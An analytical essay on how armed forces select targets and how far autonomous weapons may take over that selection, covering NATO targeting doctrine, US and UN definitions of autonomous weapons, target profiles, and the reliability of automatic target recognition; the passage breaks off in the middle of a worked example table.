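# Delegating target selection to machines: how specific target information must be, and what commanders must know

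## How armed forces choose targets, and which steps a machine can take over

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack and what to attack it with. In most attacks, a person picks the target before the weapon is launched. For example, a commander orders a missile strike on a road bridge, the staff supply the bridge's coordinates, and the missile flies to that point. Some weapons find their target after launch. A commander might send an armed drone to attack any air-defence radar it detects in an area. At launch, nobody knows how many radars are there, where they are, or which ones the drone will strike.

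The drone is an autonomous weapon system, meaning that once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention. States still disagree about exactly which weapons fit this definition. The commander chose the specific bridge to attack, but in the radar case chose only a kind of object and left a machine to select the individual one. The two launches raise the question of whether people must know which object a weapon will attack, or only what kind of object it is. Armed forces have long had procedures for building up knowledge about targets, and the debate about autonomous weapons is hard to understand without knowing them.

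### From a political mandate to one object

NATO's public doctrine for joint targeting, *AJP-3.9* (November 2021 edition), describes in detail how forces choose targets. It distinguishes deliberate targeting, the attack on targets that staffs have found, studied and approved in advance, from dynamic targeting, the attack on targets that they find or choose too late for that process. Deliberate targeting has six phases: guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), by the legal researcher Merel Ekelhof, draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. She reports that in practice the phases overlap, and that staffs move back to earlier phases as well as forward.

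The North Atlantic Council, where the member states' permanent representatives sit, gives top-level guidance by approving target sets, which are broad groups of things that serve a common function. NATO's sample list for a state adversary has 24 of them, including air defence forces, electric power, and transportation and lines of communication. The bridge would fall under transportation and the radar under air defence forces. At this stage the Council needs to know only the categories. Approving a category does little to determine what may be attacked, because the sets do not separate military from civilian facilities. A power station may belong to an approved set and still be off limits.

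The next step is discovery, the search for actual objects. Analysts work from a database of every entity that NATO has identified in its area of interest, including protected sites, and study the adversary as a system to find where it is vulnerable. Ekelhof reports that such a study can take many months and is politically awkward when the alliance is not in conflict with the country being studied. Forces might therefore run out of prepared targets within the first days or weeks of a war.

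Each target gets an electronic folder. In basic target development, analysts establish the target's identity, location, function, significance and description. For the bridge, that means which bridge it is, where it stands, what crosses it, why that matters to the enemy and what it looks like. Obvious military objects can go through this process very quickly, while complicated ones, or ones close to civilian buildings, need more time and reconnaissance. In intermediate development, the analysts add how losing the bridge would affect the enemy and how the enemy might make up for it. Intelligence staff hold most of the knowledge at this stage. By Ekelhof's rough estimate, they do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting.

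Intelligence staff then check whether the information in the folder is accurate. Staff at least one level of command above the joint task force (the headquarters that runs the operation) coordinate this quality control. The bridge then goes on a candidate target list to await validation, which is the responsibility of the operations side. A board under the task force commander, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, considers whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when troops may use force). Ekelhof adds further questions from practice, such as whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive and what would happen if it were left alone.

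Forces record the outcome on a list. The joint target list holds validated targets that the commander has not yet approved for attack. The restricted target list holds valid targets with conditions on, for instance, when or how to strike them. The no-strike list holds objects that law or policy protects. A church on that list can lose its protection if the enemy uses it exclusively to store weapons, though forces may need approval from higher command to take it off the list before they attack.

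Specialists then measure the bridge's coordinates, propose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage, the unintended harm to people and property. The commander approves the target, rejects it, or suspends the decision, perhaps for lack of intelligence. If the estimated damage exceeds what the commander has authority to accept, a higher commander decides. Approved targets go on the joint prioritized target list, a formal order to subordinate commands to engage them. By now the commander knows, second-hand, which object the weapon will hit, what the object does, what stands beside it and what harm the attack will probably cause.

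In the final check, called positive identification, the people carrying out an attack confirm just beforehand that the object in view is the approved target. NATO asks for reasonable certainty that the object is a valid military objective, and divides the check into function and location. Attackers use means such as eyesight, electronic sensors and friend-or-foe systems. They can identify a bridge mostly by its location, because it doesn't move. A mobile radar has no expected location, so the attacker has to tell from sensor readings alone that it is an air-defence radar and belongs to the enemy.

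### When the target turns up late

Dynamic targeting covers several situations. The staff may have validated a target but left it out of the current plan, they may have only a half-finished folder, or the target may be a complete surprise. In each case NATO works through seven steps, which it abbreviates as F2T2E2A:

1. *Find.* Sensors detect something, and staff decide whether it deserves further attention.
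2. *Fix.* Staff identify the object, establish its position and work out how much time they have.
3. *Track.* Sensors follow the object so that staff can maintain positive identification and watch the movements of civilians nearby.
4. *Target.* Staff check the rules of engagement and the limits on collateral damage and choose a weapon, and someone with the authority to do so gives final approval.
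5. *Engage.* The force attacks and keeps watching the situation around the target.
6. *Exploit.* Commanders use any opening that the attack creates.
7. *Assess.* Staff judge whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it.

The people involved want the same information as in the planned cycle but have less time to gather it. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari cites an admission in US joint doctrine that staff might not characterise such targets in as much detail before the attack.

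Planned and unplanned targeting also overlap. Cherry and Johnson, officers who taught international law at the US Naval War College, point out in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that planned targets go through find, fix and track as well once execution begins. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) similarly describes dynamic targeting as a process, not a type of mission. NATO has a hybrid category, the on-call target, for which staff plan the attack in advance without setting a time.

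Some of this advance planning comes close to the radar launch. The first entry in NATO's sample table of time-sensitive targets is "High-threat SAM", a type of surface-to-air missile system rather than a particular battery. The entry lists a priority, the level of command that may approve an attack, a rule of engagement and a ceiling for collateral damage. Forces are to attack with any available asset if the missiles threaten planned air operations or soon will. Attacking a loaded Scud missile launcher requires approval from a higher level, the task force commander, and the order to attack applies only if NATO's forces or key infrastructure are within range. So commanders already approve kinds of target in advance, even without autonomous weapons, but a person must still identify the specific target and authorise the attack on it.

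### A chain of filters

Many people took part in selecting the bridge. Sari concludes that target selection in general is a process in which successive sets of criteria narrow a pool of candidates. The Council applies a political filter, the analysts filter for military usefulness and sufficient evidence, the commander ranks the remaining candidates, and lawyers advise throughout. Because selection is not a single act, an armed force can hand one filter to a machine and keep the rest.

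In the radar launch, people still choose the target set, the kind of object, the area and the hours of operation. The drone detects objects, compares what it senses with the description it carries, and attacks. Sari expects autonomous weapon systems to stay confined to such late steps for the foreseeable future, because a weapon has far less processing capacity than a headquarters. This process leaves out steps in the middle. Unless the radar was already on file, nobody has opened a folder on it. Nobody has checked the intelligence about this radar, and no board has considered it except as a member of its type.

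Most machines now used in targeting assist people at earlier steps. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 US project to apply machine learning to drone footage. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Palantir's software combines data from more than 150 sources, marking possible targets with yellow boxes, and friendly forces and no-strike zones with blue ones. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, put its capacity in March 2026 at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. US forces reportedly used it to process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 operation against Iran.

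The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 active users that March. By September a Pentagon official put the number at more than 100,000, Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Not all of this growth is in targeting. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer has named logistics, force readiness and budgeting among the newer uses, according to the ExecutiveGov news report *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

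Comparable tools exist for most phases of targeting. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sorts them by phase, and Ekelhof and Sari give more examples.

| Step | What machines do today |
|---|---|
| Guidance | Very little; Blanchard and Bruun regard meaningful support for a commander's higher aims as more aspiration than fact |
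| Discovery | Maven detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images (Sari) |
| Support for validation | Israel's Habsora reportedly compares data sources, for example to confirm that a suspect telephone is at a given address (Sari) |
| Choice of weapon | The Capability Analysis Tool calculates the effects of weapons (Ekelhof); Maven recommends weapons for each target (Tom's Hardware) |
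| Collateral damage estimate | A program named DCiDE supports the calculation (Ekelhof) |
| Tracking | Israel's "Where's Daddy?" reportedly alerts operators when a chosen person's phone reaches a given place (Blanchard and Bruun) |
| Engagement | Phalanx, Patriot and Iron Dome can detect, track and shoot down incoming missiles on their own (Ekelhof) |
| Assessment | Software informs estimates of battle damage (Blanchard and Bruun) |

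Sari finds that no existing system covers the whole chain. Quality control has proved harder to automate than most steps, because judging whether a source is credible usually takes a qualitative assessment that is hard to reduce to rules. The systems in the engagement row, such as Phalanx, a ship's gun in service since 1980, defend against missiles that are already on their way. Ekelhof leaves them out of her analysis on the ground that self-defence involves no elaborate targeting process. Their long record shows that a machine can perform the last steps against fast, obviously hostile objects, but it is weaker evidence about a drone that searches the countryside for something to attack.

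### Weapons and decision-support systems

Maven and Habsora are decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets for people but do not themselves apply force. The radar-hunting drone is a weapon. Both kinds of system affect how people decide to use force, and both may use the same image-recognition methods, with the same weaknesses. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish them in two ways. First, an autonomous weapon system works only in the execution phase, while decision-support systems can be used at any point in the cycle. Second, an autonomous weapon carries out a general decision that people made earlier and fills in the specifics itself, whereas a user of decision-support software makes the specific decision.

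If the drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a radar, it will therefore attack unless something stops it. If Maven makes the same mistake and puts a yellow box around the vehicle, harm follows only if a person accepts that identification and acts on it. This human step gives some protection, though people tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement. Palantir maintains that people designate and approve the targets in every case, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart, in *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026). This is the manufacturer's assurance, and it does not establish how closely anyone checks a target before approving it.

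The same equipment can fall on either side of this distinction. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which it detects and selects a target and an operator decides whether to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the distinction has to depend on how a system is used, not on its hardware. That seems right, and a workable test is whether, in the configuration the unit is using, a person must act after the machine chooses an object and before the weapon fires.

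### Three legal rules

The law of armed conflict governs targeting, and three of its rules matter most. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, NATO presumes that it is not contributing to military action.

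*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. *Precautions in attack* are the practical steps attackers must take to comply with the other two rules. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians, give warning where they can, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations.

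These duties bind people. Cherry and Johnson cite the US Defense Department's law of war manual, under which the rules impose no obligations on weapons, even those that can determine for themselves whether to fire. They also show where in the cycle commanders meet each duty. Staff confirm that a target is a military objective during target development and estimate the harm to civilians when they compare weapons, and the commander judges proportionality when approving the attack. That judgement holds only if the facts behind it remain true until the strike. Cherry, who served on the US delegation to the international talks on these weapons, and Johnson conclude that existing law and procedure give enough control over autonomous weapons. Their argument applies most easily when the commander has a particular validated target to approve.

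Civilians use the bridge too, so lawyers have to decide whether its location or use makes it a military objective. But there is only one bridge, and the staff can study it and its surroundings for as long as the war allows. An air-defence radar is military by nature, so lawyers can usually settle its status quickly. Yet nobody can estimate the harm an attack would cause around a radar whose position is unknown, and the commander who approves the launch has to judge proportionality for whichever radar the drone happens to find.

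## From one known target to a whole class of targets

The attacks on the bridge and on the air-defence radar differ greatly in how much people decide about the target before launch. Several other ways to send a weapon also differ in this respect, and some fall between these two. The differences matter in practice because the US Defense Department and the states negotiating at the UN have both set a threshold, with extra requirements for weapons launched with less decided about the target.

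### Degrees of specificity

In the most specific case, people give the weapon a position. The Joint Direct Attack Munition is a kit that makes an ordinary bomb steer itself to coordinates. Staff have already chosen the target and its location, and the bomb only corrects its own path. If the target were a bridge that had collapsed the day before, the bomb would still hit the same spot.

Sometimes people know the object but the weapon has to recognise it. The AGM-88 HARM, an American missile, homes in on radar signals. When a crew fires it at a radar they have already identified, the missile uses the radar's signals to improve its aim. Sari does not count this as selection, because the missile does not choose between candidates.

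People can also choose a group of targets, such as one convoy, and let the weapon's sensors determine which of them it hits. With the US Sensor Fuzed Weapon, the crew chooses a column of vehicles and drops a bomb that scatters forty small warheads over it. Each warhead fires when its sensors detect a vehicle below.

When people assign a weapon a class of targets, they specify only the type of object, the area and the period. For example, operators can launch the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone made by Israel Aerospace Industries, without knowing where any radar is. The drone circles until it detects signals that match its stored library, then selects which radar to attack.

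Some weapons cover several kinds of target and rank what they find. The Phalanx gun engages missiles and aircraft and evaluates the threat they pose without operator input. The SPICE-250, a glide bomb from the Israeli firm Rafael, can be set up with several target types before a strike, and its users write the policy on when it may turn to a secondary target. People set the target types and priority rules in advance, and the weapon applies those rules to whatever it detects.

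At the far end of the range, a weapon would perform the whole targeting process, from discovery to approval. No fielded weapon does this. The example most often suggested is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge. A UN panel of experts reported its use against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020 and described a capability to "fire, forget and find". As Sari points out, even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the drone developed or validated targets on board. The description would also fit a drone searching for a class of target that people had loaded beforehand.

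### The American definitions

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, sets US policy on these weapons. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone activates it, it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The bomb on the bridge, the HARM fired at a known radar and the attack on the convoy are therefore semi-autonomous, and the Harpy is autonomous. Under these definitions, the machine selects the target when the operator specifies only a class of targets rather than a specific group.

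The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that the definitions depend on what the operator does, not on how advanced the weapon is. A semi-autonomous weapon can do a great deal by itself, but the operator must select the targets. The *HALO Act* (2026), a US Senate bill, would put nearly the same definition into law. It lists functions that such a weapon may perform, including acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, prioritising targets that people have selected, and advising on when to fire.

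The least clear term is "specific target groups", which the Pentagon explains as a "discrete group of potential targets". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says it is unclear how the department interprets this phrase, but suggests that it could in theory cover a drone that uses computer vision to pick out a particular formation.

With some exceptions, mostly for defensive systems, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon does not, which gives the armed services a reason to describe a doubtful weapon as semi-autonomous. The wording leaves some room to do so because it defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what they are *intended* to do. A missile that can choose among tanks, but is meant for use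 against one tank that the crew has picked, fits both definitions. The 2023 update narrows this gap. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that semi-autonomous weapons are now exempt only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.

### The UN group's characterisation

The Group of Governmental Experts discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. From 2024 to 2026 it worked on a "rolling text", which its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between rounds of talks. The version of 5 June 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of one or more weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without its operator intervening.

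Under subparagraph 1A, a system still counts as autonomous even if a human has determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics in advance. It does not count as autonomous if the personnel who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets to be engaged by the system".

The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) did not yet contain this exclusion. Subparagraph A stated only that a system stays in the category even if an operator sets "the parameters of the target(s)", so nothing explicitly excluded a homing missile fired at a known radar. In March 2026 the chair added an exclusion for cases in which people choose the specific target or targets, and by June had extended it to groups.

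The result is close to the American line, but the two texts differ on whose choice of target counts. In the directive, an "operator" is a person who operates a platform or weapon system. Subparagraph 1A also covers planners and commanders, so it clearly includes a target that a headquarters picked days earlier.

The characterisation became paragraph 25 of the report that the Group adopted in September 2026. Hours before the adoption, the chair presented the paragraph and read out the understandings behind it, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Since the June version, "can" had become "is capable of", and "group of targets" had become "specific group of targets". The chair explained that the characterisation depends on a system's capability. The Group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's primary function or the purpose of its design, so it declined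 to rely on intention in the way that the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does.

The chair also explained the difference between a group and a class. A specific group is one the personnel have determined themselves, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If people name only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the system still falls within the characterisation. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to the text. The wording may still change, because in November states gave the Group two more years to turn its work into an instrument (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

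The capability test and the exclusion are hard to reconcile. Suppose a crew launches a Harpy at one radar whose position they know. The Harpy is capable of selecting targets by itself, but people have determined the specific target in this attack. Read literally, the characterisation would exclude the drone for this launch and include it for the next. That cannot work for rules on design and testing, which have to apply before any launch. It makes more sense to apply the exclusion to a particular use, while the weapon remains subject to whatever rules apply to its design. New Zealand asked for something similar in the final week. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one of the meetings, its delegate wanted states to read the exclusion narrowly, without implying that excluded systems or uses escape otherwise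 relevant safeguards.

### Identify, select and engage

The Group also argued for two years about which tasks a weapon must perform without human intervention to count as autonomous, and the answer changed repeatedly. Most of the versions below come from Sari's history of the talks. The July 2024 wording comes from *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), in which the campaign group Article 36 welcomed it.

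| Text | Tasks the system performs |
|---|---|
| Group's conclusions, 2019 | "identification, selection or engagement" |
| July 2024 | "select and engage" |
| August 2024 | "identify, select and engage", or support for these tasks |
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" |
| May 2025 | "select and engage" |
| December 2025 and June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage" |

If a definition covers only systems that perform every task it lists, each added verb narrows the category. States that wanted a broad category feared that including "identify" would create a loophole. A government could give a person a token role in identification, such as loading the description of a tank, and then argue that the weapon does not identify targets by itself. Many delegations therefore preferred "select and engage", with identification understood as part of selection. The campaign coalition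 Stop Killer Robots (2025) also urged states to keep the characterisation broad.

Other states feared that the category would be too broad. If "select" covers every way a weapon finds its target, it might include homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully. These states argued that identification and selection are distinct phases of targeting and that the text should name both. Some of those who wanted the tasks joined by "and" cited the Group's 2019 conclusions, although the 2019 text uses "or".

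Part of the trouble is that "identify" has no settled meaning. Sari finds at least five in the Group's debates:

- detecting that something is there
- confirming that an object is the target people chose
- matching an object to a stored profile
- drawing up that profile before launch
- classifying an object as a lawful target

The definition of "identification" can change which weapons count as identifying targets entirely by themselves. If it means drawing up the target profile, no present weapon qualifies, because people always do that. If it means only detection, almost any missile with a seeker qualifies.

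The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has used "select" in different ways. In 2015 it treated identification as part of selection. In September 2025 it proposed restoring "identify" as a separate task, defined as scanning an environment and matching what is there to a predetermined profile. The chair restored the verb in December but left out the definition. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair added subparagraph A to address the worry that the extra verb would narrow the category. By August 2026 the ICRC was defending the whole characterisation, insisting in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that states must not weaken it or reduce its scope.

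Sari would drop "identify" again and keep subparagraph 1A. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), he argues that people and machines share both identification and selection, so it makes little sense to assign either task wholly to one side, and that what matters is who determines the specific target. This is persuasive because subparagraph 1A already addresses both fears. Under it, a weapon loaded with a description of a tank stays in the category, while a homing missile fired at a chosen tank falls outside it.

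In 2018 the United Kingdom suggested that Phalanx detects targets using parameters its controller has specified, but cannot both detect and select them by its own reasoning. By that standard, hardly any weapon in service would be autonomous. Under subparagraph 1A, however, it does not matter that people set the parameters.

### Weapons near the line

A lock-on-after-launch missile leaves the aircraft before its seeker has found the target. The crew has a particular tank in mind, fires towards it and relies on the seeker to pick it up in flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) lists certain "fire and forget" missiles among semi-autonomous weapons. In a 2025 paper to the Group, which Sari quotes, the United States said that operators generally fire lock-on-after-launch weapons when they expect the missile to find the target they intend to strike. The classification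 therefore depends on that expectation. If the missile locks on to a different tank nearby, a person still selected the target, and the weapon carried out that selection wrongly.

The prediction gets worse as the search area grows. Suppose scouts last saw the tank one minute before the missile arrives, and the tank can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction. It must be within one kilometre of where they saw it, an area of about 3 square kilometres. After ten minutes it could be anywhere within ten kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Making the delay ten times as long makes the area a hundred times as large, so another tank is much more likely to be inside it.

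If the crew lets the seeker accept any tank in that larger area, the missile is attacking a class of targets, as Sari recognises, even though the hardware is the same. A reasonable test is whether the crew has good grounds to expect the chosen tank to be the only match within the seeker's reach, not whether the area exceeds a particular size.

States argued about this in the final week of the talks. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. Ireland agreed that the June wording left a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer the system operates and the further it travels. Israel objected to a reference to the moment of engagement. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate argued that once people have determined the specific target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by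 the human".

Israel is right that a person chose the target. But once the tanks have been on the road for ten minutes, that choice may no longer be enough to identify which one the missile should hit, and something else has to determine it. The understandings that the chair read out before the adoption did not cover how long such a choice remains valid.

Mines raise a different problem. Once a person arms a mine, it can explode without any further human decision, which on a literal reading is very close to selecting and engaging a target. Sari answers that a mine typically does not discriminate or choose between candidates, and only reacts to whatever sets it off. This argument works for a simple pressure mine, but less well for an anti-vehicle mine that explodes under a truck and not under a person, since that mine also responds only to certain sensor readings.

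Mines are probably left out because other rules cover them. The US directive expressly excludes mines, and in the Group the United States pointed to a separate protocol to the same convention that already regulates them. The exclusion does not mean that people know more about a mine's targets, since someone who lays a mine may know less about what it will hit than someone who launches a Harpy.

The hardest boundary to draw is between a group and a class, because a commander can describe almost any class as a group. For example, a commander might call "the enemy's tanks in this province" a group, although the phrase describes a class limited by location. Bangladesh warned that the wording "specific group of targets" might allow a system to identify individual targets within a broader category. Bangladesh, the ICRC, Panama and Colombia preferred "group of specific targets", which would make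 clear that people have determined each member. Spain and South Korea thought that the word "specific" was sufficient in its existing position.

Under the chair's explanation, an attack with the Sensor Fuzed Weapon falls outside the characterisation if the crew chooses which column to attack. Under the wording that Bangladesh wanted, the crew would also have to determine which vehicles in the column were targets, and that check might reveal a civilian bus that had joined it.

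One way to tell a group from a class is to check whether its membership is fixed. Suppose people have observed twelve tanks in a column and chosen to attack them. If a thirteenth drives up after launch, it is not part of the group they chose, but it belongs to the class of tanks in the area. A weapon that carries only a general description of a tank cannot distinguish it from the other twelve. The attack stays limited to the group only if the area is small enough, the time short enough or the description exact enough to exclude other tanks. Otherwise, the weapon will attack anything nearby that matches the description, including tanks that people did not choose.

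## Target profiles: what a machine can be told to look for

A commander who sends a pilot to attack air-defence radars can expect the pilot to understand the order. A weapon needs the same order expressed as things its sensors can measure, such as a radio signal, a weight or a pattern of heat. No sensor measures whether an object is military or belongs to the enemy. People therefore choose sensor readings that usually come from the objects they want to hit, and these readings make up the weapon's target profile. The weapon will attack objects that match the profile, even if they are not the kind people meant to hit.

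### How a class becomes a profile

The campaign group Article 36 set out a general model of target profiles in a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes. Someone who fires an artillery shell specifies where and when it will strike. With other weapons, people specify what to strike. Sensors collect data, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if the data fit the target profile. The analysis can be as simple as the compression of a spring. In the paper's example, an anti-personnel mine explodes when anything presses on it with more than 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine when the weight exceeds 150 kilograms. The makers of the anti-personnel mine may have had enemy soldiers in mind, but children and cattle are also heavy enough to set it off.

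Moyes concludes that a profile only ever approximates what people intend. Some civilian objects will match it and some real targets won't. How many of each depends on five choices:

1. *The class.* People decide what kind of object the weapon may attack, for example mobile missile launchers, and check that such objects are lawful targets.
2. *The observable features.* Engineers choose measurements that distinguish the class from other things. The sensors limit this choice, since a weapon with only a pressure sensor can respond only to pressure.
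3. *The stored description.* Engineers can put known signals into a signature library, a collection of recordings with which the weapon compares whatever it detects. For visual appearance they usually train a classifier, which is software that works out its own criteria from many labelled images.
4. *The match threshold.* Real detections rarely fit the description perfectly, so people set how close a match must be. A stricter threshold prevents some wrong attacks but makes the weapon miss more real targets.
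5. *The rule for engagement.* People decide what follows a match. The weapon might attack at once, compare several matches first, or break off under certain conditions.

A mistake at any of these points can go unnoticed. Suppose a commander wants to attack armoured vehicles with a weapon that responds to engine heat. If the testers tried it only on armoured vehicles, they might report that it recognises armoured vehicles, and the commander would not learn that it also attacks buses. Moyes therefore wants testers to find out everything that can trigger the weapon, including things nobody wants to hit. A narrow profile carries less of this risk. Few other objects will match the recorded sound of one particular warship, though the weapon may miss that ship if it sounds different during the attack.

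Trained classifiers are harder to check than springs or libraries. People may be unable to tell which image features the software responds to, and the objects it wrongly matches may not look like targets to a person. Moyes also suggests prohibiting profiles that can change while the weapon is in use, because the weapon could then stop following the profile the commander approved.

Designers could add profiles of things the weapon must not attack, for example by making it hold fire when it detects a red cross. Moyes is wary of this because many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings are not always visible. The weapon would also weaken the legal presumption of civilian status, since it would spare only the people and things it recognised as protected. He finds simpler cases more acceptable, such as a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross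 its line of fire. He suggests that commanders estimate civilian harm as if the protective profile did not work. The profile could then prevent some mistakes without encouraging commanders to take greater risks.

### A radar signal and a learned shape

Two weapons show how much depends on the choice of feature: the Harpy, the radar-hunting drone, and a weapon that Sari models on Rafael's SPICE-250 glide bomb but gives a wider task than the bomb normally has.

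| Choice | Harpy | Search weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Hostile air-defence radars | For example, mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns |
| Observable feature | Radar transmissions | Appearance in camera images |
| Stored description | Library of known signals | Trained classifier |
| Match threshold | People set it before launch | People set it before launch |
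| Rule for engagement | Attack on a match, break off if the signal stops | Rank the matches, track one, confirm it before impact |

The Harpy looks for radar signals, which are an unusually good feature for identifying targets. An air-defence radar has to transmit to find aircraft, so the drone confirms its target by the same feature that defines the class. Sari argues that if the drone has matched the signal correctly, there is no further question about what the object is. The signal also shows that the radar is switched on, and if the enemy switches it off to escape, the drone aborts its attack.

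This profile still has gaps. The library may lack a new radar or contain a wrong entry, and an enemy can transmit false signals. Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics of war at Hamburg University of Technology, notes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that weapons that home in on radar may also hit civilian radar stations. The signal also doesn't show whether the radar stands in an empty field or beside a school.

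The SPICE-250 works from camera images. According to Rafael, the bomb learns the characteristics of a target type before the strike through deep learning, which trains software on large numbers of examples. In standard use, the pilot picks the target type during the flight and assigns a target to each bomb, so the software only has to find an object that a person has already chosen. Sari considers what would happen if people sent such a weapon to search an area for vehicles whose positions nobody knew.

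The weapon would then depend on what Sari calls proxy features. A camera records outlines, textures and shadows, and the software responds to whatever combination went with "self-propelled gun" in its training images. A burnt-out gun or an inflatable copy may have the same outline as a working gun, and a net may change a working gun's outline. The weapon also has to track the object between recognising it and hitting it, and could lose it and pick up the vehicle next to it. Sari also warns about software that keeps adjusting its features or its threshold during use, because this would start to change the class of targets that people had approved.

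### Recognition outside the test conditions

Engineers call this kind of software automatic target recognition. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes its two stages. Detection finds possible targets in a large image, and classification determines the type of each. Much of the published testing uses synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes and works in darkness and through cloud.

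For more than 25 years, the main test for software that identifies vehicles in radar images has been MSTAR, a public set of images of ten types of military vehicle. The best current software identifies about 99% of them correctly, according to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026). The standard version of the test is easy because the training and test images were taken from nearly the same angle, 17 and 15 degrees below horizontal. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes harder versions that use angles of 30 and 45 degrees. The 99% figure also measures only how well the software tells the ten types apart, not how often it would mistake an ordinary lorry for one of them.

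*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* also reports an experiment in which the researchers removed the vehicles from a newer set of images, ATRNet-STAR. The software still named the right vehicle type 63.3% of the time, although it should have done no better than guessing if it relied on the vehicles. The researchers checked that the shape of the blanked-out patch did not reveal the type, so the software had partly learned to recognise the places where each type of vehicle had stood. When the test images came from a different kind of scene, removing the background raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, which suggests that the background clues had become misleading.

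A model trained on large collections of radar images relied on the background even more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs. In the same experiments, accuracy depended on how close the viewing angle was to the nearest angle in the training images, not on how many angles they covered. More data therefore helps only if it covers the angles from which the weapon will view its targets.

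Terrain causes similar trouble. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the newer image set, reports great difficulty with changes of scene, especially for vehicles among trees. Its researchers had found no good method for handling changes of scene and angle.

Camouflage affects finding a vehicle and identifying its type differently. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of photographs of military vehicles under branches, netting and multispectral camouflage, which disguises an object at several wavelengths. Most are close-ups from ground level, so the software can usually find the vehicle, but it has difficulty telling similar types apart. The set includes the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, which a profile for enemy tanks might need to distinguish. If both armies use the same model, even perfect recognition of the type would not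 separate enemy from friend.

From further away, finding the vehicle is also hard. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) presents an image set in which a tank fills only about 1/5,000 to 1/4,000 of the picture. The set lists metal tanks and plastic tanks as separate categories, which makes it one of the few public resources close to a test of decoys. Few public measurements show how well recognition works against decoys and battle damage, although both are common in war.

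Software trained on civilian images may perform badly on military vehicles, and *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) calls recognizing them a considerable challenge. All these tests used research software, and a manufacturer with access to secret military images may do better. But the results give a commander good reason to doubt that an error rate measured in one place will hold in another.

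### The same recogniser in two areas

Even a dependable error rate would not tell the commander how many attacks will go wrong. As an illustration, suppose a weapon's software correctly matches 90% of missile launchers and wrongly matches 2% of lorries. The weapon sees each object once and attacks every match. A commander could send it to either of two areas:

| | First area | Second area |
|---|---|---|
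| Launchers present | 20 | 2 |
| Lorries present | 180 | 998 |
| Launchers attacked, on average | 18 | 1.8 |
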